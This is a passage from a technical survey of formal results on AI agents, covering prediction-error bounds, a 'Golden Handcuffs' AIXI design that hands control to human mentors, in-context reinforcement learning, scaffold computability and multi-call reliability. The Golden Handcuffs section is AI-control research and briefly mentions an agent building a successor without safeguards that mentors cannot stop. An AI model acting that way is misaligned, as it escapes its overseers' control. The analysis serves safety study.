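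Suppose $\mu$ has a prior weight of 1/1,000, $\kappa$ is 100 and $\eta$ is 0.001. If $\mu$ can be identified from the history before the agent takes the action that training rarely covered, $\Gamma$ is 100,000 and the bound is about 69. If nothing distinguishes $\mu$ from the other environments before any of the predictions that count, $\Gamma$ is at most 100 and the bound is 0.07. The rarity of the environment then doesn't raise the bound, because the predictor could learn the same predictions from all the other environments. Both kinds of rarity can still affect a prediction when the rare action comes first, for example if the agent takes it in round one, recognizes the environment in round two and makes the prediction in round three.

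The worst case occurs for Solomonoff-style mixtures. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments allow an excess error of order $\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. This matches the upper bound up to a constant. The construction extends Li and Teng's, in which a predictor predicts at random after a rare prefix. In Suwandi's version, the random predictions begin only if the agent also switches to a new action after the prefix. The policy $\pi$ always switches, but $\beta$ does so in only a small fraction of episodes, so the flaw appears in even fewer training episodes than the prefix appears in. Computable predictors can have this flaw too, though the proof doesn't show that training produces such predictors.

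More data helps only if it is of the right kind. If a fraction $\gamma$ of training episodes follow $\pi$ throughout, $\kappa$ is at most $1/\gamma$, so 1% of episodes is enough for $\kappa\leq100$. Adding new tasks while collecting all the data with the same behaviour policy makes rare environments more common but does not change the policy ratio.

### From prediction errors to bad decisions

An agent's designers care less about its predictions than about what it achieves. Let $V$ be the expected return of a policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For every policy $\pi$ and every number $c\geq1$, Suwandi proves that

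$$\big|V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\rho}\big|\;\leq\;\delta_\pi(c)+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}.$$

Here $\delta_\pi(c)$ is the probability that at some point in the episode the agent enters a poorly covered branch, meaning one more than $c$ times as likely under $\pi$ as in training. The bound can therefore be useful even if $\kappa$ is infinite, as long as the agent rarely enters branches absent from the training data.

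With $c=100$ and $\eta=0.001$, the square-root term is about 0.19. If the agent also has a 1% chance of entering a poorly covered branch, the predicted return can be wrong by about 0.20. A planner may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it chooses, each by this much, so its choice can be about 0.39 worse than the best. Making the square-root term ten times smaller requires an $\eta$ a hundred times smaller.

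Neither term can be dropped. Suppose the behaviour policy always takes a safe option that gives a reward of 1 half the time. A second option gives the same reward 90% of the time, but the predictor gives that a probability of 10%. Training never tests this prediction, so $\eta$ is zero. The planner stays with the safe option, so it loses an average of 0.4 per episode and never gets the data that would correct the prediction.

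The square root matters when two options are nearly tied. Suppose a risky option pays off 45% of the time, but the predictor gives it a 55% chance, and it appears in 1% of training episodes. The planner chooses it over an option that pays off 50% of the time and loses 0.05, although $\eta$ is only about 0.0003. Small errors do no harm when the best policy has a clear lead. For example, if there are finitely many policies, all with $\kappa\leq100$, and the best policies lead the rest by 0.1, an exact planner is certain to choose a best policy once $\eta$ is below about 0.00007 bits.

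### Whether a language model meets the assumptions

Suwandi's theorems concern what an agent will achieve, and they apply to any architecture, including a language model that predicts what its tools will return, provided the responses have a maximum length. The theorems would connect formal models to language-model agents if someone could check their assumptions on a real agent, but a model trained on whole transcripts may violate several of those assumptions.

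A language model trained on agent transcripts learns to predict actions and responses together, but the theorems need a model that predicts the response to any given action. Wyeth and Hutter's work on joint AIXI showed that a good predictor of the joint record may not provide such a model. The theorems also require that the behaviour policy, which chose the recorded actions, used only the recorded history. A programmer who already knew where the bug was would violate this condition, because her choice of file to open would carry information that the transcript doesn't contain. The theorems about decisions further require an agent that comes close to maximizing predicted return. An ordinary language-model agent generates its next action directly instead of comparing predicted returns, and its accuracy at predicting actions doesn't limit its errors in predicting responses.

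When a scaffold drops part of the context, $\eta$ is at least the amount of information about later responses that was only in the dropped part. For example, if every episode ends with a tool returning a random 40-bit key that was dropped from the context, $\eta$ is at least 40 bits, and training cannot reduce it below that.

Low perplexity doesn't show that the assumption holds either. Perplexity is log loss per token on an exponential scale, so it is no better than log loss for finding $\eta$. The value bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if $c\eta$ is under 2.9 bits. Even with $c=1$, an excess log loss of 0.01 bits per token would add up to more than this within 300 tokens of tool output. A test on unrelated text, or on transcripts from the old policy, also doesn't show how well the model predicts in branches that only the new agent will enter.

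### Golden Handcuffs

If an agent's predictions are least reliable where it has little experience, it could hand over control there. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design a version of AIXI that does this. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of a large loss.

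The agent has one or more mentors, which are policies its designers trust, such as human operators. A mentor acts in its place on two occasions:

- *Handover.* If the highest return the agent can expect falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- *Exploration.* At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a while. These periods get longer in proportion to the logarithm of $t$.

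The mentors' share of the work shrinks slowly towards zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, exploration alone takes up about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 25% around the billionth.

The safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognize from the history, such as a command that deletes the backups. If $E$ has never happened, one hypothesis is that everything continues as before until $E$ happens, and every reward after that is $-L$. This pessimistic hypothesis fits all the data so far and is only slightly longer than the ordinary one, because it adds just a program that recognizes $E$. If that program has $K(E)$ bits, the pessimistic hypothesis keeps a probability of about $2^{-K(E)}$, up to a constant factor. With $L=999$ and a probability of 0.002, the expected return after $E$ is at most $0.998\times1-0.002\times999=-1$, so the agent will choose a different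 action or hand over.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L\geq2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the reference computer, the agent's own planning never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. Their capability guarantee is that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first $T$ steps grows at most slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. The capability guarantee requires realizability and a real environment that never gives a negative reward.

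A larger $L$ extends one guarantee to more events but weakens the other. To cover events that take 20 bits to recognize, $L$ has to be about a million, even if $C$ is zero. The bound on the agent's shortfall contains the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, so with this $L$ it rules nothing out until the agent has taken more than $10^{38}$ steps. The agent might do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

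Ebtekar and Cohen mention other limits. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result beyond its mentors. The mentors must be safe, even in situations that the agent's earlier actions created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might then be unable to stop the successor.

Nobody can compute this agent, so a working version would need a learned predictor in place of the exact mixture. Suwandi asks what would remain of the guarantees. Stretching the range of returns to $[-L,1]$ multiplies the value error by $L+1$. If $b$ is the largest value error before stretching for any policy the planner considers, an exact planner makes the same handover decision as the ideal agent whenever the ideal agent's expected return is more than $(L+1)\,b$ from the threshold.

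This condition is hard to meet. With $L=999$ and the earlier error of 0.19, the margin is about 190, while even the most confident agent is only 2 above the threshold. Designers can raise the threshold by the margin so that the agent never misses a handover, but this agent would then hand over at every step. A fully confident agent can be certified to keep control only if $b$ is below 0.002, which for $c=100$ means an $\eta$ of about a ten-millionth of a bit. The requirement is stricter after rare histories, and dangerous histories are likely to be rare. If a history had probability $p$ in training, the excess loss on the rest of the episode can be as high as $\eta/p$.

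The guarantee about avoiding events does not carry over to an agent that acts on a learned predictor. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and action B does the reverse. The exact agent values both actions at 1/2 and breaks the tie by choosing A. If a learned predictor overrates B even slightly, the approximate agent chooses B. Neither agent hands over, since both expect a good return. But if a reward of 0 is the disaster to avoid, then in the first environment the exact agent always avoids it and the approximate agent never does. The example shows that an approximate agent could make the same handover decisions as the exact agent and still be unsafe between handovers. Suwandi points out that it is not a counterexample to the original theorem, which has different assumptions.

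### Transformers that learn to act from their context

Another line of research trains a transformer to output good actions directly, without an explicit planner. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer. Each training example is a record of actions and rewards from one task, labelled with the best action for that task. After training on many tasks, the network chooses actions in a new task with its weights fixed, and its only information about that task is the record.

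The theory resembles the log-loss argument for text. At the optimum of training, the network gives each action the posterior probability that it is the best one. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. If the record of past choices and payoffs makes it 70% likely that arm A is best, the network picks A 70% of the time. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that explores efficiently because it keeps trying any arm that might still be the best.

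Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, worked out what happens with limited data. Over $T$ steps, the total reward of the trained network differs from that of the algorithm it imitates by at most a constant times

$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right),$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of training records, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of networks, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best network in the class is from the target. The distribution ratio $\mathcal R$ is a coverage term like Suwandi's $\kappa$. It equals 1 if the imitated algorithm also collected the data. If the target always takes one particular action and the data come from random choices between two, $\mathcal R$ is $2^T$, which is about a million after 20 steps.

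Lin and colleagues also constructed transformer weights that approximate three standard algorithms with near-optimal guarantees, including Thompson sampling. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, object that these constructions are too complicated and that there is no evidence training can find them. They studied a simpler problem, estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn. For a simplified transformer without the usual softmax, they proved that one of the global minimizers of the training loss makes each layer perform one step of temporal-difference learning. This method corrects the estimate for each state using the reward received there and the estimate for the next state.

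Training may not reach a global minimizer, but *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that it reaches the right weights if it starts close enough to them. The paper's single-layer network learns to carry out updates that improve a policy from its own experience. After training on 5,000 random problems, each with nine states and four actions, the network was tested on 100 new ones and closely tracked the algorithms it had learned from. A version with one head of softmax attention, the kind of attention that language models use, did worse.

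*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) extended the result to Q-learning, which can improve on the policy that collected the data. The paper's network uses softmax attention to pick out the best next action, and a temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply it does so. Lower temperatures come closer to Q-learning but make training harder. Near the solution, the number of training steps grows as $\tau^{-5}$, so halving the temperature requires 32 times as many steps.

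These theorems still don't cover language-model agents. Liang and Lai, and Mo and colleagues, train their networks to copy the updates of a known algorithm. Their prompts contain numerical rewards and the algorithm's current parameters, whereas a coding agent gets a request in words. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its own algorithm out of standard softmax attention, but warns that the construction "says nothing about what trained softmax models do".

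Even small networks trained for this purpose depart from the theory. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested decision-pretrained transformers on three kinds of bandit problem. A posterior sampler should choose in the same way if someone reorders the record or replaces an arm's rewards with others that have the same average. The networks failed all of these tests. Two variants also predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues could give them the martingale test that Falck and colleagues had used on language models. Both failed it in nearly every setting. When Chen and colleagues changed the architecture so that order could not matter, the networks still failed the other tests.

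With 5,000 samples each, the tests detect even tiny departures, so these failures may have little effect on decisions. In one type of bandit, a variant that failed the tests earned almost as much as Thompson sampling. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the difference in total reward and doesn't require the network to match Thompson sampling exactly. So good performance is weak evidence that a network is doing Bayesian inference.

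## What scaffolded language models can compute

Most of the theorems so far treat an agent as a single predictor and leave out its scaffold. A different scaffold can change which problems the agent can solve, even if the model's weights stay the same. Researchers have begun to define scaffolds precisely enough to prove how much difference the scaffold makes.

### Agents as graphs of text functions

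The simplest definition treats every component of an agent as a function on text. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, write $\mathcal L$ for the set of all token sequences up to some maximum length. A language model is then a function

$$f:\mathcal L\to\Delta(\mathcal L),$$

which takes a prompt and gives a probability distribution over responses. A tool such as a search engine has the same form, because the agent sends it text and gets text back. An agent template is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are models or tools, and its arrows show where each output goes. A node can run once every node that feeds into it has finished.

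Liu and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that helps someone word a message. Separate nodes list advice, draft candidate messages, describe the likely audiences, simulate their reactions and pick the best candidate. The design comes from a cognitive model in which speakers choose their words by imagining how listeners will respond. Liu and colleagues argue that designers should borrow more templates from cognitive science and classical AI, because the space of possible designs is too large to search by trial and error.

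A precursor, the CoALA framework (Sumers and colleagues, 2023), sorts language agents by their kinds of memory and action, using concepts from older symbolic models of the mind. Liu and colleagues note that it leaves open how to build such agents. Labels like these can also cover very different things. Fan and Lan (2026) point out in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that a "memory" may be a checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store or a library of executable skills.

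A graph without cycles fixes the order of calls in advance, so a template on its own is usually called a workflow. A coding agent's loop can run for any number of passes, so it fits the definition only if each pass through the graph starts from the updated state of the previous one, which Liu and colleagues allow. The definition then covers nearly every system people build, and like Hutter's general definition of an agent, it yields no predictions. Proving anything more requires a rule for how the scaffold creates contexts and a limit on what it can store.

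### Calls, returns and the stack

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, supply both. They define a recursive agentic system as a pair $(\mathcal S,\mathcal F)$. The generators $\mathcal F$ are language models and tools, which here are deterministic functions from text to text. The scaffolds $\mathcal S$ are deterministic programs that can make two kinds of query:

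- $\mathrm{GEN}_\ell(u)$ sends the text $u$ to generator $\ell$ and receives its output.
- $\mathrm{SELF}_j(u)$ starts a new run of scaffold $j$ on the text $u$ and waits for its answer.

For example, a prover scaffold might draft a mathematical proof and call a verifier scaffold to check it. If the verifier finds missing steps, it calls the prover on each one, and these calls can lead to further calls.

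The smallest system of this kind is the recursive model, which has one language model and one fixed scaffold. The scaffold keeps a stack of contexts, and the model sees only the top one. The model writes until it either calls itself on a subtask $q$ or returns an answer $a$. The scaffold then changes the stack in one of two ways:

$$[\ldots,\;y\;\text{call}(q)]\;\to\;[\ldots,\;y,\;q]$$

$$[\ldots,\;p,\;y\;\text{return}(a)]\;\to\;[\ldots,\;p\,a]$$

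A call suspends the current context $y$ and opens a new one that contains only $q$. A return deletes the top context, including all the reasoning in it, and adds the answer to the end of the parent context $p$. The computation ends when the bottom context returns.

One of their sample puzzles asks whether a group of scientists can decide who joins a project without breaking any of five conditions. Conditions 1 and 2 mean that Alice and Carol must make the same choice. Condition 3 requires at least one of them to join, and condition 4 forbids both from joining. (The fifth condition doesn't matter here.) Slightly simplified, the search begins like this:

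| Step | What the model does in the top context | Stack afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls "Alice in" | puzzle / Alice in |
| 2 | Calls "Alice in, Carol in" | puzzle / Alice in / Alice in, Carol in |
| 3 | Finds that condition 4 fails and returns "no" | puzzle / Alice in |
| 4 | Calls "Alice in, Carol out" | puzzle / Alice in / Alice in, Carol out |
| 5 | Finds that condition 2 fails and returns "no" | puzzle / Alice in |
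| 6 | Has no options left and returns "no" | puzzle |
| 7 | Calls "Alice out" | puzzle / Alice out |

The second half fails the same way, and the bottom context returns "no". For puzzles like this one, Yang and colleagues use a variant of the rules in which every context also includes the original problem and the parent context keeps both the question and the answer.

The global space of a stack is the total number of tokens in it, and the local space is the length of its longest context. If the three contexts after step 2 have 300, 200 and 100 tokens, the global space is 600 and the local space is 300. Only the local space has to fit into the model's context window, since the scaffold can store suspended contexts elsewhere. The theorems therefore limit local space but not global space.

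### What each kind of scaffold can solve

Let $S$ be the local space, which must be at least large enough to hold the input and may grow with the input's length. Yang and colleagues compare three ways of using this space. The last column of the table gives the result when $S$ is polynomial in the input length. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class it can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME is the class it can solve in exponential time.

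| Use of contexts | Problems solvable with local space $S$ | If $S$ is polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| One context that only grows | All that take time $S$, and none that take much more than $S^2$ | P |
| One context that the scaffold summarizes, or recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need memory $S$ | PSPACE |
| Recursion to any depth | Those that take time $2^{O(S)}$ | EXPTIME |

A machine limited only by exponential time can fill exponentially many memory cells. A machine with only $S$ cells can also run for exponentially many steps, but it has to reuse those cells. Recursion makes up for the missing memory by recomputing values when they are needed.

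Suppose the model must compute the contents of cell 500 in some machine's memory after a million steps. It first calls itself to compute which cell the machine was reading and writing at step 999,999. If that was another cell, then cell 500 did not change in that step, and the model calls itself again to compute the contents of cell 500 at step 999,999. If it was cell 500, the model uses further calls to compute the machine's state and the symbol it read, then looks up what the machine wrote. Each context holds only the input, a few short answers, and the step and cell numbers, which take about 20 bits each.

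Saving context this way makes the computation far slower. The model discards each context when its call returns, so it answers the same questions repeatedly, and the bound on the number of calls grows as $4^T$ for a computation of $T$ steps. For 20 steps, $4^T$ is about a trillion. Storing earlier answers would avoid most of this repetition, but the basic recursive model has nowhere to keep them. The stack can also become exponentially deep.

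The proof uses a transformer with hand-constructed weights for each problem. The transformer's attention averages over only the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use softmax. Its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the context.

Yang and colleagues also prove upper bounds for every recursive agentic system. If each run of a scaffold stores at most $L$ symbols, it can receive only exponentially many different texts. An outside program can list them all and fill in a table of the scaffold's answers in time $2^{O(L)}$. So no scaffold in the class can solve more problems than the plain recursive model with the same local space, up to constant factors. If the recursion depth is fixed, the program can keep the open contexts in memory, so $O(L)$ memory is enough. Summarization is the special case with no recursion. Both bounds assume that the tools are no more powerful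 than the bounds allow.

If an agent's sub-agents cannot start sub-agents of their own, its recursion has a fixed depth, so within this theory it can solve no more problems than an agent using a single context with good summaries.

### Whether the separation is proved

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that recursion "strictly surpasses" any method confined to a single sequence, but part of this claim depends on an unproved assumption. The advantage over a context that only grows is certain, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that exponential time solves more problems than polynomial time. The advantage over summarization requires PSPACE to be smaller than EXPTIME, which they later describe only as "widely believed". P is smaller than EXPTIME, so PSPACE must differ from at least one of them, but nobody has proved which. If PSPACE and EXPTIME were equal, a summarizing agent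 with polynomial context could solve everything that a recursive one can.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a run of AI proofs that settled several of complexity theory's oldest questions in November, but none of them separates PSPACE from EXPTIME. He now expects a proof that P differs from NP before long, while Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) warns readers not to expect AI to settle that question soon. A proof that P differs from NP would imply that P is smaller than PSPACE, but not that PSPACE is smaller than EXPTIME.

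### Training models to recurse

Yang and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether trained networks benefit from recursion. The first used SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on step-by-step records of a backtracking search like the one for Alice and Carol. They trained it on easy puzzles (4 to 19 conditions) and medium ones (20 to 30), then tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of these levels and 100 hard ones (31 to 50).

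| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 52.9% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The other models are much larger, but they are older general-purpose models that received only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of fine-tuning on the right search procedure. On the hard puzzles, 64 correct out of 100 is probably better than chance, though the uncertainty is about nine points either way.

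The second experiment is a fairer test of recursion because all the models had the same training. The task was to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. Three copies of a transformer with 3.2 million parameters learned from an exact search, written out in a different format for each copy. The first format kept the whole search as a single growing text. The second, from an earlier method called PENCIL, kept a single context but replaced finished parts with their results. The third used calls and returns.

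| Measure | Growing context | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search predicted correctly, ordinary positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search predicted correctly, longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct final answer, ordinary positions | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct final answer reached by a valid search | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest active context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

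The first two rows measure whether the network predicts every token of the search when given the correct earlier tokens. In the next two, the network had to generate the search itself. All three formats gave nearly perfect final answers, but the network with the growing context often reached them without a valid search. Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts can work because the board is small and there are only two possible answers.

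Recursion helped most with longer searches. These had about ten times as many tokens as the searches in training, but the average length of a single context rose only from about 29 tokens to 31. The recursive network therefore processed more contexts of about the same length as in training, while the network with the growing context had to process texts far longer than any it was trained on. Recursion used more tokens in total in the long searches, an average of 9,876 compared with 6,956 for the growing context.

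### Universality with an external memory

The upper bounds for recursive agentic systems leave out writable files, which most coding agents have. In that theory, a tool always returns the same output for the same input, and any text the scaffold stores counts towards its limit. A file on disk breaks both conditions, because reading it returns whatever the agent last wrote there, and the disk can hold far more than the context window.

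With an external memory, a single model with short prompts can in principle carry out any computation, without recursion. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed this for Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model. On its own, a deterministic language model that reads a bounded amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, so it cannot check, for example, whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long text are balanced. Schuurmans added a dictionary that stores values under names, and a loop that moves text between the dictionary and the model by simple pattern matching. He kept the loop simple so that the added power could not come from the scaffold's own processing.

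The system imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. This one has 15 states and two symbols. In each cycle, the loop does the following:

1. It fetches the stored prompt for the machine's current state and inserts the symbol from the current cell.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, whose output gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
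3. It copies these into the dictionary and starts again, unless the machine has stopped.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 possible prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picked its most likely next token, and every output was correct. No other prompt can come up, so the simulation stays exact however long it runs.

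The proof assumes that memory is unlimited and that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. The first assumption is as reasonable here as it is for a laptop, which also computes correctly until it runs out of memory. The proof uses very little of the model's ability, since a table with 29 rows could replace the model. Working prompts were still hard to find. Several other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get Flan-U-PaLM to follow "if, then, else" instructions reliably.

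### Universality from decoding alone

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removed the separate dictionary and used the model's own output as the memory. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) develop this approach in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They use a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that works on one string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds one or two new ones to the end according to a rule, and moves one symbol forward. The string can grow without limit and serves as both program and memory.

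Their universal Lag system has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search found a system prompt that makes Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, an open model, apply all 1,857 correctly, again always choosing the most likely token. The model still needs a small program around it, because ordinary decoding adds tokens to the end of the context until the window is full. The program instead moves a window along the string from the beginning, so that the model eventually reads everything it has written.

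Lewandowski and colleagues obtained the same result for untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a codebook, which translates the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the network and the network's outputs back into symbols. For networks above a certain size, which depended on the architecture, they found codebooks that let the network follow every rule. They conclude that training makes a language model's existing ability to compute easier to program in ordinary language, rather than creating that ability. However, random weights contain no information about the rules, so the codebook has to supply it.

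They also argue that language models' failures at planning or logic cannot come from an inherent limit on what the models can compute. This is correct for a model with unlimited memory and no restriction on the prompt, but it is little help to a user who writes an ordinary request and gets a wrong answer.

### What an agent could do and what it will do

Most of these results are existence theorems. The recursion theorem shows that suitable weights exist for each problem, and the universality results show that suitable prompts or codebooks exist for particular models. None of them shows that training finds such weights, or that an agent given a request in words will use its contexts as the proofs require. In the SAT experiment, the model trained on backtracking search got 36 out of 100 hard puzzles wrong, although the procedure solves all of them when executed without mistakes.

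The upper bounds, by contrast, hold for every agent in the class whatever its weights, so they could in principle rule out some behaviour of a real agent. They are far too loose to do so in practice, because even a context of 1,000 tokens allows computations of around $2^{1000}$ steps, more than any physical computer could complete.

Schuurmans's result comes closer to a bridging result in that it covers an actual language model in a scaffold, and he checked its main assumption on that model, prompt by prompt. It predicts behaviour exactly, but only for a system that receives nothing except those 29 prompts. It gives no reason to expect that the same model would fix, or try to fix, a failing test.

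Universality, the ability to run any program, makes an agent's behavior harder to predict in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the computation will stop. The same limit applies to a universal agent with unlimited memory, so no method can determine for every prompt whether the agent will finish.

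## How reliable a system of many model calls can be

The proofs about scaffolds, including those for recursive agentic systems, assume that every model call gives the right output. Other papers assume that each call fails with some probability and calculate how often the whole system succeeds.

Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and a single model call gets a step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Making three calls at each step and taking the majority answer raises this to about 97%, because a step now fails only if at least two calls err, which happens about three times in 10,000. But suppose half of each call's errors fall on steps that every call gets wrong. The majority answer is then wrong on about 0.5% of steps, so the chance of a perfect run is only about 60%, and making a thousand calls at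 each step would raise it only to 61%.

### How much a vote is worth

The classical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

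independent ones. In the example with shared errors, $\rho$ is about 0.5, so the three calls count as 1.5. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which is about competition mathematics, gives the case of eight attempts with $\rho=0.3$, which count as 2.6. No number of attempts would count as more than 3.3.

Errors can be correlated even if the calls have no influence on each other. A model that is right 99% of the time might have a 1% chance of error on every question, or it might always get the same 99 out of every 100 questions right and always get the other one wrong. Voting across repeated calls removes nearly all the errors in the first case and none in the second.

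### Repetition with an imperfect judge

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) considers a fixed question with a definite answer, such as finding a particular word in a text. The model is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, and each attempt starts from a fresh context. All $N$ attempts are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$, so with $p=0.6$, five attempts all fail about 1% of the time.

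The system still has to pick out a right answer. A judge, which is another model call, accepts right answers with probability $q^+$ and wrong ones with probability $q^-$. The chance that it accepts none of the $N$ answers is

$$\big(1-p\,q^+-(1-p)\,q^-\big)^N.$$

With $q^+=0.75$ and $q^-=0.25$, this is about 1.8% for five attempts. Rautenberg and Schippkus call this the failure rate of the pipeline, but it leaves out wrong answers that the judge accepts, so a pipeline whose judge accepts everything has a failure rate of zero. In this example, 18% of accepted answers are wrong. If the system puts each accepted answer to a further vote of $K$ judge calls, that share falls to 2.5% for $K=5$ and 0.3% for $K=17$.

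The two researchers tested their formulas with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on three word-extraction tasks, and the results of 10,000 runs matched the predictions. However, the judge was a program that gave the wrong verdict at random a quarter of the time, so its errors were independent by design. The repeated attempts did come from a real model, but their independence is not very surprising, because each one was a fresh random draw from the same model with the same prompt.

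The probabilities in these theorems are for a single question. If a real judge misreads that question, $q^-$ may be above one half, and then more votes from the same judge make a wrong answer more likely to pass. Using a different model as the judge may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

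### The refinement loop and its 4/δ bound

A coding agent usually revises a failed attempt until it passes a check. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models this process as an absorbing Markov chain, which moves at random between states until it reaches one it cannot leave. The modeled system generates code, compiles it, finds loop invariants (conditions that hold on every pass through a loop) and uses a solver to check the proof that the code is correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, and the system repeats each stage until it succeeds. A stage takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average, so all four stages take $4/\delta$ on average, or 8 attempts if $\delta=0.5$. The paper presents this as an upper bound, but in the model it is the exact average.

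The result requires $\delta$ to be the same for every stage and program, and not to change after failures. If $\delta$ is instead 0.9 for half of the programs and 0.1 for the rest, its average is still 0.5, but the average number of attempts is about 22. A run of failures would then be evidence that the program is a hard one, so the expected remaining time would go up. If the model cannot complete some stage, the loop never ends.

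Dantas and colleagues also state that the chance of needing more than $k$ attempts is at most a constant times $(1-\delta)^k$, and they recommend using this limit to set timeouts. The limit is wrong for four stages in a row, where the chance shrinks more slowly, roughly as $k^3(1-\delta)^k$. With $\delta=0.5$, the chance of needing more than 20 attempts is 0.13%, over 150 times their limit.

Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials, all of which ended in a verified program, after an average of very nearly $4/\delta$ attempts. They simulated the trials by drawing random numbers from the formal model's own distributions, which took a tenth of a second of processor time in total, so the trials check only the arithmetic. The researchers leave tests with real language models to future work.

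### Networks of agents as error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds checks that each cover several bits of a message, so that a receiver can recover lost bits. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, apply the same mathematics to agents. They model a task as many claims, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". Some agents judge single claims, while others check whether a group of claims is consistent. An agent may give no verdict, a check may time out, and a message may get lost. The theory assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct.

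Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with a mistake in step 3. The agents for steps 1 and 2 judge those steps valid, and the agents for steps 3 and 4 give no verdict. A check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is valid. A check on steps 1 to 3 fails, and because steps 1 and 2 are valid, the mistake must be in step 3. If the agent for step 2 had also given no verdict, the failed check could not have shown whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong, and further rounds of messages would not have helped.

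Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik derive the share of claims that stay unresolved in large random networks, which can jump suddenly. In a version taken from coding theory, each claim belongs to three checks, and each check covers six claims and reports only whether an odd or even number of them are true. If no checks or messages fail, the network resolves nearly every claim as long as fewer than about 43% of the agents give no verdict, but a substantial share stays unresolved above that point. The paper also proves that, in large networks, no other method leaves fewer claims unresolved on average if it passes messages only between neighbours and never gives a wrong verdict.

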